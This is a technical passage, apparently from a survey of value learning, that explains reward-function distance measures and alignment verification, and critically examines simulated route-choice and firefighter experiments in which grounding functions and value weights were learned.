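No expert can easily say which trip is better for a stranger who gives efficiency 60% of the weight. Graded comparisons show the size of the gap between two trips on each value, so researchers could use them to calculate the correct answer for any weights, provided that the experts use the same scale for both values. Researchers would also find the wrong sustainability score without adding a new road, because the true label for the north road against the south road is 0.953 and the learned function predicts 0.900.

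### Distances between reward functions

In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned reward R̂ with the true reward R for every state and action. The simplest summary is the root-mean-square difference, √(mean of (R̂ − R)²). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this measure can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 produces a large difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rewards 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are almost identical numerically, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

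In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such harmless differences. It is computed in two steps.

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping and added constants:

   C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

   Here S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws.

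2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the earlier example with one state and three actions, the true sustainability scores were 3, 2 and 1, and the learned scores were 3, 1 and 2. With only one state, the standard form just subtracts the mean, which gives 1, 0 and −1 for the true scores and 1, −1 and 0 for the learned scores. The correlation is 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5. The visitation counts would be the same, because both functions score the same action highest.

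Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits regret, which is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. The limit applies even if the transition probabilities change, as long as the transitions used to calculate the distance cover those the policies produce.

One experiment by Gleave and colleagues distinguishes reproducing behaviour from recovering a reward. A simulated object had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, produced policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05 on the true reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward itself. But new policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7.

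A reward learned from pairwise comparisons produced a new policy that scored −5.57, and the reward also worked when the wall was moved. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.07, compared with 0.57 and 0.78 for the rewards learned from demonstrations. This is encouraging for learning what values mean from comparisons, but the result comes from a single small task with computer-generated labels.

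The distance between two rewards depends on which trips researchers use to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's trips and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random trips. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The distance on the expert's trips did not predict this poor score because the expert had no reason to go near the remote spot.

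Later measures of the distance between reward functions differ from earlier ones in which transitions they include and which differences they ignore. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The distance it proposes, DARD, uses the environment's actual transitions.

The STARC family of distances also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible next states, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance standardises the two rewards, divides each by a measure of its size and calculates the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, a guarantee that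 EPIC lacks. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

Estimating these distances from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it should have had a STARC distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimates still ranked the candidate rewards in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from only a few sampled transitions.

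All of these distances ignore scale, so applying any of them to one value at a time is not enough to check a grounding function. For instance, doubling every efficiency reward leaves the distance for each value at 0. Measuring the distance between the weighted totals for many sets of weights would detect the error.

All of this requires a true reward or a substitute for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute once on a large set of human data, then comparing it with models trained with fewer resources. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, a model within 0.10 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true reward. With people, however, nobody can measure how far the substitute is from the true reward.

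### How few questions can certify an agent

Measuring a whole reward function may be unnecessary if the aim is only to decide whether an agent will behave acceptably. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest "driver's test" that would settle this for any agent. They call a policy π ε-value aligned with a person's reward R if, from every starting state s,

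V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V* is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve, and V^π is the expected reward that policy π achieves, both measured by R. If ε = 0, the agent must behave optimally by the person's standards.

One test assumes that the agent acts optimally for a weighted sum of features, and that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. For every pair of a best action and a worse one under the person's reward, the agent's weights must favour the best action. Each pair gives one linear inequality on the agent's weights, and the agent passes if its weights satisfy all of them.

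In the sustainability example, let c and n be the agent's penalties for carbon and noise. Journey 1 requires 2c + n > 0, and journey 2 requires c + n > 0. The learned penalties, c = 1 and n = 0.2, satisfy both conditions, so the agent passes, and it does behave optimally on the original roads. The elevated road adds the condition 2n > c, which the agent fails because 2n = 0.4 and c = 1. It now loses 1 unit of true reward on journey 1, so it is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 1.

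The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask:

- **The agent's weights:** one question is enough.
- **Its reward in particular states:** at most one question per feature.
- **Its expected future reward:** at most k(d + 1) questions, where k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow an action.
- **Its preferences between trajectories:** the number of random pairs needed grows only logarithmically.
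- **Its action in particular states:** no number of questions can certify exact alignment, because a policy with a random element may act differently next time.

Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulation. When a simulated person answered the questions, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used only six questions selected from 100. In a first pilot, a test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate. This gap is a reason to be cautious about the perfect scores, although a pilot is limited evidence.

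They also prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward. The verification would therefore still hold if the actions or transition probabilities changed, for example because of a new road. However, the tester has to know the person's reward, be free to build any environment, and see the agent's whole policy in each. A software developer can't rebuild a city's streets to test a navigation system, but could try something similar on invented maps.

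### Limiting the loss when the true reward is unknown

Researchers can use demonstrations alone to estimate how much worse a policy might perform than the demonstrators. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) starts with a worst-case limit. If the absolute values of the reward's weights add up to 1, the policy can fall short of the demonstrators by no more than the largest difference between their average totals for any single feature.

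A policy that always takes the highway averages 0.03 more time and 0.08 less fuel than drivers who take it on 90% of trips, so it does at most 0.08 worse than they do. It would do 0.08 worse only if the reward favoured burning fuel, which is hardly plausible for people who mostly take the highway.

Brown and Niekum therefore concentrate on plausible rewards. They draw many reward functions from the distribution that the demonstrations support, calculate the policy's loss under each, and sort the losses. With 1,000 independent draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper limit on the loss under 95% of the plausible rewards, with 95% confidence. In their navigation and driving simulations, this limit was tighter and more accurate than one based on feature totals.

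The method shows some of the ambiguity in the demonstrations. If the experts' choices are consistent with many different penalties for noise, a policy that takes the elevated road will have a large loss under some of them. But the distribution depends on a model of how demonstrators choose, and it covers only the listed features, so leaving noise off the list would hide this risk.

### Judging a function by the data it was fitted to

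Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjusts a reward until the predicted visitation counts match the demonstrations. A small difference in visitation counts therefore shows that the algorithm worked, and citing it as evidence for the reward is circular. Zhou and Li distinguish fitting the data from fitting the task. Fitting the task requires every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one, and the demonstrations alone do not show which policies are acceptable.

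Setting aside some of the data for testing removes only part of the circularity of checking a value function against the behaviour it was learned from. New trips by the same drivers can show that the algorithm didn't just memorise particular routes. But if those drivers are wrong about which routes save fuel, the new trips will contain the same mistake, and a function that has learned it will score well. When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned functions, and they expect the largest group of similar functions to be the most likely to be correct. But functions trained on the same mistake will also resemble each other.

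Different kinds of held-out data test different assumptions:

- **New people** can show whether others share the learned meaning. Members of the second uHelp community would have rejected a fairness score learned from the first, however well it predicted new judgements by the first community's members.
- **New places** can show whether the function relied on a local coincidence, such as fuel and travel time always rising together.
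- **New options** can show whether it handles trade-offs that the demonstrators never faced, such as the elevated road.

Even a varied test set can miss the cases that matter most. Skalse and colleagues note that test results support conclusions only about data similar to the test set, and that optimising a reward moves behaviour away from such data. A planner looks for the trips with the highest learned scores, and some may score highly only because the learned function is wrong about them. Researchers could therefore have the planner choose trips in a new city, then ask experts who supplied none of the training data to compare those trips with the alternatives, one value at a time.

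## Simulated drivers: sustainability, security, comfort and efficiency

Researchers can run all of these checks in a simulation, because they wrote the true reward themselves. A group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has built two such simulations, with artificial drivers on a road map of part of Shanghai. The map comes from a dataset that also contains real taxi routes, but both experiments used computer-generated trips.

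### Generated trips between real places

The first simulation appears in *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues, 2025). The framework works with any learning algorithm, but the researchers used only inverse reinforcement learning for the drivers. They inferred what a value means from trips that served it as well as possible, and priorities from the routes that drivers with different value systems chose.

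The researchers took 100 pairs of starting points and destinations from real routes, then discarded the routes and generated new ones. They described each road by three properties and divided each property by its largest value on any road, so that every property has a maximum of 1. Each scale therefore depends on a single extreme road, and adding one very slow road to the map would change what every driver's weights mean.

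Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues report that the learned value systems are coherent with the observed route choices. This is evidence that the functions reproduce behaviour, but they could do so without recovering the values. The groundings were also simple, and the researchers left more complex ones to later work.

In the second simulation, published in 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the drivers' priorities, but they learned the groundings from graded comparisons.

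### What each road costs

The 2026 map has 714 road segments, and all drivers head for one predefined destination. Roads have unlimited capacity, so there are no traffic jams and no driver affects another.

The three values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Each is the negative of one cost, and a segment's cost is its length multiplied by a fixed number for its type of road:

| Road type | Fuel | Comfort cost | Time |
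|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

For example, a trip over two units of primary road and one of residential road costs 44 in fuel, 61 in comfort and 95.25 in time. A trip over three units of tertiary road costs 21, 24 and 150 respectively. The first trip is faster, while the second is more sustainable and more comfortable.

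The lengths and road types come from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, but the numbers in the table are the researchers' own simplification. The time column equals 1,000 divided by 70, 20, 20, 40, 15 and 15, which look like assumed speeds. Faster roads are supposed to be less comfortable, but the table follows this rule only loosely, since unclassified roads are the second fastest and have the lowest comfort cost.

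Many people would find a wide main road more comfortable than a back street. The algorithm never uses the names of the values, so a researcher could rename the comfort column "security", on the grounds that fast roads are more dangerous, without changing any result. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover a formula that its designers chose, not whether that formula matches what people mean by comfort.

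The three costs also need similar scales, or time would dominate because its numbers are larger. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that they divided each cost by its total on the most costly path. That should give ordinary trips scores between −1 and 0, but the average scores they report range from about −4.7 to −10.2. Dividing by the most costly segment, as in the 2025 simulation, would fit these numbers better. The drivers' weights depend on these scales, so the difference affects how to interpret them.

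### Groundings that ranked every pair correctly

To create training data for a value, the computer generated trips of up to 50 segments. At each junction it took a random turn with probability 0.8 and otherwise the best turn for that value. The random turns gave the learner many bad trips, which real drivers would rarely supply.

The rest of the procedure was the same in the road simulation and in a second one about firefighters, apart from the size of the datasets:

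- The computer calculated every graded label from the true reward.
- A chain of comparisons connected all the trips.
- Training ran for 200 iterations, and the researchers repeated it ten times with different random seeds.
- They tested the result on 1,000 random pairs of trips, with a tolerance of 0.04 for ties.

The road experiment used 7,000 comparisons among a pool of 2,500 trips. The learned groundings ranked all the test pairs correctly under each of ten sets of weights. They also gave every individual road segment almost exactly its true score, which is a much stricter test than ranking whole trips.

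This result is about as good as possible, but the task was easy. For each segment, the network received the fuel, comfort and time costs with their signs reversed. The true sustainability reward is the first of these inputs, so the network only had to learn to put all the weight on fuel. The three weights had to be non-negative and add up to 1, which left two free numbers to learn for each value.

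A harder version of the test would give the network only the type and length of each road. The network would have to learn the rate of fuel use for each of six road types and multiply it by the length, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot do. Outside a simulation, the designer may not have a feature that equals the value. The perfect score confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, as the three propositions predict, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they don't.

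The labels were also free of noise. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 makes some labelling errors harmless and others worse. If an expert exaggerates, so that her labels imply twice the true difference in sustainability, the network would need a weight of 2 on fuel to match them. The weight can't go above 1, so the network puts all the weight on fuel and happens to return the true reward.

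A cautious expert whose labels imply half the true difference causes more trouble. The best fit would be a weight of 0.5 on fuel and 0 on the other costs, but the weights have to add up to 1. If the three costs vary independently and by similar amounts, the closest the network can get is roughly 0.67 on fuel and 0.17 on each of the others. "Sustainability" would then include some comfort and travel time, although the expert was thinking only of fuel. Without this constraint, the network would learn the correct meaning at half the scale.

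### Drivers whose priorities came back wrong

In the next experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated ten drivers, each of whom always took the best route according to her own weighted sum. The learner had to recover each driver's weights. The table shows averages over ten runs, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
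|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.615, 0.007, 0.377 | 98.6% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
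| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The learned policies matched the drivers' visitation counts exactly in every run. From any segment on the map, the learned function gave the same route to the destination as the driver's, except where two routes had equal scores.

The weights themselves were less accurate. The second driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the learner gave it 15% of the total weight. It also gave efficiency less than half, when the true weight was two-thirds. Software that used these weights to explain her choices would wrongly report that she had accepted a slower trip partly for the environment.

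Neither errors in the groundings nor a shortage of data caused this. The researchers repeated the experiment with the true groundings and found that the learned ones added no further error. They also calculated the visitation counts from the driver's policy instead of estimating them from a sample of trips, so the learner had complete information about what she would do from every segment. Someone who observes a real driver sees only the few routes she uses, and even more sets of weights would fit those.

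The algorithm stops changing the weights once the predicted visitation counts match the driver's. Any weights that reproduce the routes meet this condition, so the result depends partly on the starting weights.

This also means that the averages in the table can look better than the individual runs. The driver with equal weights got almost exactly the right weights on average, but only 98.3% of her pairs were in the right order. The driver with weights of 0.33, 0.67 and 0 had larger errors in her average weights, yet 99.6% of her pairs were in the right order. The most likely explanation is that the errors in the first driver's weights went in different directions in different runs and cancelled out. Her accuracy also varied more between runs than any other driver's.

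The model has no negative weights, so any error in estimating a weight of zero must be upwards. Nine of the ten drivers ignored at least one value, which makes 12 zeros in the table. The estimates for all 12 were positive, from 0.004 to 0.148. A small positive estimate is therefore poor evidence that a driver cares about a value.

### Why fuel and time are hard to tell apart

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors in the weights to a correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Cars tend to burn less fuel on fast roads, so the same segments often score well on both values, and different weights can explain the same trips. In their results, when one of these values gets too much weight, the other usually gets too little. The weight on comfort is off by 0.075 for the second driver and by no more than 0.025 for the others.

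The cost table partly supports this explanation. The six road types form 15 pairs. In eight, the same road is better on both fuel and time. In four, one road burns less fuel but the other is faster, and in the other three, the roads tie on one of these costs. The more comfortable road is usually worse on each cost, burning more fuel in nine pairs and taking longer in nine pairs.

A driver who chooses a primary road over a residential one of the same length gives up comfort to save both fuel and time. Her choice shows that comfort isn't all she cares about, but not whether she wanted to save fuel or time. This is why the learner recovered comfort's weight fairly well but confused the weights of the other two.

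However, the correlation across road types is only about 0.3 if each type counts equally. Driving on secondary and tertiary roads uses the least fuel but is quite slow. A choice between a tertiary road (7 for fuel, 50 for time) and an unclassified road of the same length (20 for fuel, 25 for time) would therefore separate the two values, but the map apparently offers few such choices that matter on the way to the destination. Every cost is also proportional to length, so a detour over the same kinds of road is worse on all three values, and avoiding it reveals nothing about a driver's priorities.

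The average scores of the drivers' trips are more direct evidence. Three of the drivers gave comfort a weight of 0.33 and divided the rest differently:

| Weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Average sustainability | Average comfort | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | −6.798 | −8.991 | −4.819 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −6.796 | −8.993 | −4.819 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | −6.766 | −9.061 | −4.813 |

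The first two drivers are almost indistinguishable, although one ignores sustainability and the other gives it as much weight as any other value. The third driver gives no weight to efficiency, yet her trips are slightly faster on average than those of the first, who gives it a weight of two-thirds. This is because she accepts slightly less comfort, and because the roads that save fuel on this map mostly save time too.

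A driver who cares only about sustainability and one who cares only about efficiency score similarly on both values. The efficiency driver scores 0.159 (2.4%) worse on sustainability, and the sustainability driver scores 0.049 (1%) worse on efficiency. The gaps are much larger for a driver who cares only about comfort, who scores 22% worse on sustainability and 13% worse on efficiency than the drivers who care only about those values.

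Comparing average scores is therefore a very weak check on this map. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the learned weights lead to almost the same averages as the true ones, but so would many other weights. For the second driver, the average comfort of the original and learned policies differs by 0.133 even though the routes are the same. That is larger than any difference between the first two drivers in the table above. The researchers attribute such differences to the random choice of starting points and to routes with equal costs.

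### Where the wrong weights would matter

The learned weights for the second driver work perfectly on the trips she was already making, but they can fail when she has to choose between other roads. Suppose a city offers her a primary road and a tertiary road of the same length. To put the costs on similar scales, we can divide each column of the cost table by its largest entry. (The experiment's own scales depend on the map, so its numbers would differ.)

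| Road | Fuel | Comfort cost | Time | Total cost, true weights | Total cost, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Tertiary | 0.280 | 0.267 | 0.750 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

She would take the primary road because it is much faster. The learned weights rank the tertiary road higher because they understate how much she cares about time and overstate how much she cares about comfort and fuel. The developer could not have detected this error from her earlier trips, because both sets of weights predict those trips exactly.

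The problem did show up in the test on random pairs, where one pair in 20 was in the wrong order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard accuracies above 95% as evidence that the learned functions generalise well to trips that no driver would choose. That is reasonable up to a point, since the learner had observed only optimal behaviour, but many random pairs are easy to rank. If one trip is twice as long as another over the same kinds of road, it is twice as bad on every value, and the two will be ranked correctly whatever the weights. It would help to know how often a deliberately wrong guess, such as equal weights for every driver, gets the order right, because 95% would not be impressive if that guess scored 93%.

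Pairs of trips between the same two places would be a harder test, because fewer of them would differ mainly in length. More destinations should also help, because a driver heading somewhere else may have to choose between a fast road and an economical one, a choice she never faces on the way to the first destination. The 2025 simulation used 100 pairs of places, while the exact match in 2026 covers routes to a single destination.

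Developers could also report every set of weights that fits a driver's choices, instead of a single set. If she always takes the best route, each choice gives a linear inequality in the weights, as in Ng and Russell's original formulation. Linear programming can find the smallest and largest weight that each value could have, given that the three weights add up to 1. For the second driver, the range for sustainability would include 0 and any weight at which a run of the algorithm had stopped. A developer could then see that her trips don't show whether she cares about sustainability, and ask her.

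## Simulated firefighters: professionalism and proximity

In the road simulation, the network's inputs included the true score for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also ran a second simulation, in which an action's score depends on the situation. For example, evacuating a burning building saves people if anyone is inside but wastes time if it is empty.

A firefighter in this simulation has to deal with a fire in a residential high-rise while serving two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, which includes protecting oneself. Proximity means responding to the needs of the community, above all by saving lives quickly.

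### A scenario designed for training recruits

*Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes the training exercise from which this scenario comes. Recruits in Catalonia discuss conflicts between values in the classroom, but this may not prepare them to act on those values under pressure. In the exercise, a trainee chooses one action after another, and the software scores each on both values. It then shows the trainee alternatives that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving them on one value would make them worse on the other. The feedback might be that entering the building immediately showed commitment to the victims but put the firefighter's safety at risk.

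Osman and her co-authors chose the two values in consultation with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade. The scores measure whether an action is what the brigade expects in that situation, regardless of how it turns out. Other brigades might have different expectations. Many fire services in Ecuador, for instance, traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan brigade explicitly prioritises its firefighters' safety. Nobody has tested the software in real training yet.

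Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much the two values conflict. A cautious firefighter who assesses the situation, puts out the fire and only then evacuates four people scores 0.83 on professionalism and 0.12 on proximity, where 1 is the maximum. Each step counts 0.7 times as much as the one before, so rescues that begin at the fifth step add little. Their algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal ways of handling the same fire. In the one with the highest proximity, the firefighter starts evacuating people at once and scores 0.48 on professionalism and 0.74 on proximity.

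### States, actions and scores

Five features describe the state: the intensity of the fire (none, low, moderate, high or severe), the number of occupants (0 to 4), whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter's knowledge of the situation is good or poor, and the firefighter's health (four levels, from perfect to incapacitated). This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. With five actions, there are 2,000 state-action pairs. (The text of the accepted manuscript mentions 1,200 states and seven actions, but the features and actions it lists give 400 and five, as in the published version.)

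| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Someone is inside | 1 − 0.2 × fire − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Fire is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire is burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire is burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
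| Update knowledge | Knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Any action | The action is pointless | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Any action | The firefighter ends up incapacitated | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Pointless actions include evacuating an empty building, fighting a fire that is already out and preparing equipment that is ready.

Each evacuation removes one occupant. Containing the fire lowers its intensity by one level and aggressive suppression by two. In a strong fire, the firefighter loses a level of health by evacuating without both equipment and knowledge, or by suppressing aggressively without either one. The fire never grows by itself and no occupant dies, so delay has no downside apart from the lower proximity scores for preparing and gathering information.

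### An evacuation that scores worse with better knowledge

In the formula for evacuation, the fire counts from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and knowledge is 0 if poor and 1 if good. Evacuating someone from a moderate fire scores 1.0 on proximity in either case. On professionalism, the scores are

- with poor knowledge: 1 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.6
- with good knowledge: 1 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5

The firefighter who knows less about the building therefore scores higher. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes evacuation as less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. Osman and colleagues also give the highest score to evacuating when there is no fire and the firefighter knows the building well.

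The mistake is still in the published version and comes from the original environment, where visibility plays the role of knowledge. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain the last term of the formula as a penalty for reduced visibility. But in their worked example, evacuating with no fire and good visibility scores 0.9 instead of 1, because they applied the formula as written. Replacing "knowledge" with "1 − knowledge" would correct the formula.

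A mistake of 0.1 in the formula can change which order of actions scores highest on professionalism. Suppose the fire is out, four people remain inside and the firefighter's knowledge of the building is poor. Updating that knowledge before the first evacuation scores 1.0 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6. Waiting until only one person is left scores 3 × 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 4.9, so the formula favours finding out about the building when the job is nearly done. With the corrected formula, updating first would score 5.0 and updating late 4.7.

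The learning experiment could not reveal this mistake because the computer calculated every label from the same formula, so a perfect learner would reproduce the reversed sign. Comparisons by firefighters probably would reveal it. If the first trajectory is an evacuation with good knowledge and the second is the same evacuation with poor knowledge, the formula gives a label of 0.475, but an expert who considers it more professional to be well informed would answer above 0.5.

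The specification has other problems of this kind:

- Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a professional firefighter as one who contains a fire only with adequate equipment, but containing it scores 0.8 with or without equipment.
- Evacuation and aggressive suppression become dangerous at fire level 3 and ruin the equipment at level 5. These thresholds match "moderate" and "severe" if the levels run from 1 to 5. The scoring rules number them from 0 to 4, and then level 5 does not exist.
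- In Osman and colleagues' description, evacuating without equipment or knowledge injures the firefighter even if there is no fire. The 2026 rules require a strong fire, missing equipment and poor knowledge all at once.

All of these are easy to correct once somebody notices them. But even though the environment has only five actions and two values, researchers at two institutions published the same reversed sign. This is a reason to learn groundings from people's judgements, or at least to check hand-written ones against them.

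### Learning rules that depend on the situation

For each value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 graded comparisons among 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps. The rest of the training protocol was the same as for the roads. The network received the action and the five features of the state as one-hot codes.

A weighted sum of these inputs could not represent the rules, because the effect of one input depends on the others. If the building is empty, for example, evacuation goes from the best action for proximity to one of the worst, but the score for containing the fire does not change. The network therefore had three hidden layers, with 50, 100 and 50 neurons, to represent these interactions. A hyperbolic tangent function then kept the output between −1 and 1. The function never quite reaches these limits, so a small error remains wherever the true score is exactly −1 or 1.

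The learned groundings ranked between 98.7% and 99.5% of random pairs correctly, depending on the weights, compared with 100% in the road simulation. The individual scores were also less accurate than those for road segments, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute to the rules being harder to learn.

These percentages are high, but random pairs are probably an easy test here too. A pointless action scores −1 on both values, far below any useful action. Two random trajectories will often differ mainly in how many pointless actions they contain, so a function that recognises pointless actions will usually rank the pair correctly. It could still miss finer distinctions. For example, correcting the knowledge term would change a trajectory's professionalism by at most 0.4, because there are at most four people to evacuate, so a learned function with that term the wrong way round might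 still get a high percentage. Pairs that complete the same rescue in a different order would be more informative.

### Weights recovered almost exactly

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then simulated six firefighters, whose weights for professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with the rest of the weight on proximity. With the true groundings, the algorithm recovered all the weights to three decimal places. With the learned groundings, no weight was off by more than 0.002, so errors in the groundings had very little effect on the weights. The resulting value systems ranked 99.2% to 99.6% of random pairs correctly.

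The learned policies also behaved like the originals. With the learned groundings, the averages of the original and learned policies never differed by more than 0.021. By comparison, moving 0.2 of the weight from proximity to professionalism raises a firefighter's average professionalism by 0.11 to 0.14 and lowers average proximity by 0.09 to 0.14. This check is much better evidence here than for the drivers, whose averages barely changed when weight moved between sustainability and efficiency.

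The paper also reports a difference in visitation counts of less than 0.005. This is an average over 2,000 state-action pairs, and a policy visits few of them in one episode, so the difference may be larger than it looks. How small it is depends on the sum of a policy's counts, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not give. If two policies have no state-action pair in common, the total difference is twice that sum.

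| Sum of one policy's counts | Largest possible average | Meaning of an average of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (all steps count) | 0.05 | 5 steps in 50 differ |
| 10 (episodes end early) | 0.01 | 5 steps in 10 differ |
| 1 (counts are proportions) | 0.001 | Impossible, so any policy would meet the bound |

The stated horizon of 50 actions suggests the first row, but the reported alignment scores don't fit it. Without a severe fire, an episode has at most nine useful actions: four evacuations, three steps of containing the fire, one update and one preparation. The other 41 actions would each score −1, making the total strongly negative, but the reported averages are between 4.2 and 5 for professionalism and between 2.9 and 3.6 for proximity. Scoring most likely stopped once the building was empty and the fire was out, as in the original environment, although the paper describes the task as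 having no fixed goal states.

The figure of 0.005 may also come from rounding, since the learning curves give the final error to two decimal places and anything below 0.005 rounds to 0.00. The actual error could be far smaller, and the accurate weights suggest that it is. But an error below 0.005 doesn't by itself rule out quite different behaviour, so the recovered weights are the main evidence that the method worked.

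### Why the drivers' weights were harder to recover

| | Drivers | Firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly by the groundings | 100% | 98.7–99.5% |
| Difference in visitation counts | 0 | Under 0.005 |
| Largest error in a weight | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the value systems | 95.0–99.8% | 99.2–99.6% |

The drivers' weights were much less accurate than the firefighters', even though the drivers' groundings were better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Professionalism and proximity conflict more often, so a firefighter's choices are better evidence of which one she values more.

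Another difference, probably just as important, is that the drivers always took the best route, whereas the firefighters chose partly at random, with better actions more likely. Suppose the fire is moderate, knowledge is good, and a firefighter can either evacuate someone or contain the fire. Evacuating scores 0.8 higher on proximity and 0.3 lower on professionalism, the same gaps as between the two routes in the running example. If we ignore later steps, a firefighter who always chose the better action would evacuate whenever professionalism had less than 8/11 of the weight, so watching her would not show whether its share was 0.2 or 0.6.

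A firefighter who follows the maximum-entropy model evacuates 64% of the time if professionalism's share is 0.2, 59% if it is 0.4 and 53% if it is 0.6. Every change in the weights alters how often she evacuates, so exact frequencies reveal the exact weights. The two simulations differ in both respects and in the number of values, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. Simulating drivers who sometimes take a worse route would help separate the effects of these differences.

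The simulated firefighters choose randomly according to the same formula that the learning algorithm assumes, which makes learning from them unusually easy. Real firefighters would follow that formula only approximately. As with the drivers, the algorithm received exact visitation counts. Someone who observed only the choice between evacuating and containing would need more than 800,000 observations to estimate professionalism's share with a standard error of 0.002, even knowing that the weights add to 1. A few hundred would be enough to tell a share of 0.2 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence. Complete episodes would reduce these numbers because each contains several informative choices, but an accuracy of 0.002 is still unrealistic for a real person.

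The groundings would also take over 330 hours of expert time, assuming 10,000 comparisons for each of the two values at one minute per comparison. When Osman and colleagues designed the scenario, they considered learning the meaning of the values from observed behaviour or structured feedback. They instead wrote the rules by hand with experts, because data on firefighters' behaviour are often scarce or difficult to collect.

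## Simulated societies whose members weigh values differently

In both earlier simulations, the algorithm learned each agent's weights separately. A developer with thousands of users may not have enough data on each one, and would find that many sets of weights hard to summarise. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes SVSL-P, an algorithm that groups agents with similar priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues presented it at the AAMAS conference in 2026. SVSL-P learns one grounding function for the whole society, and a set of weights and a policy for each group.

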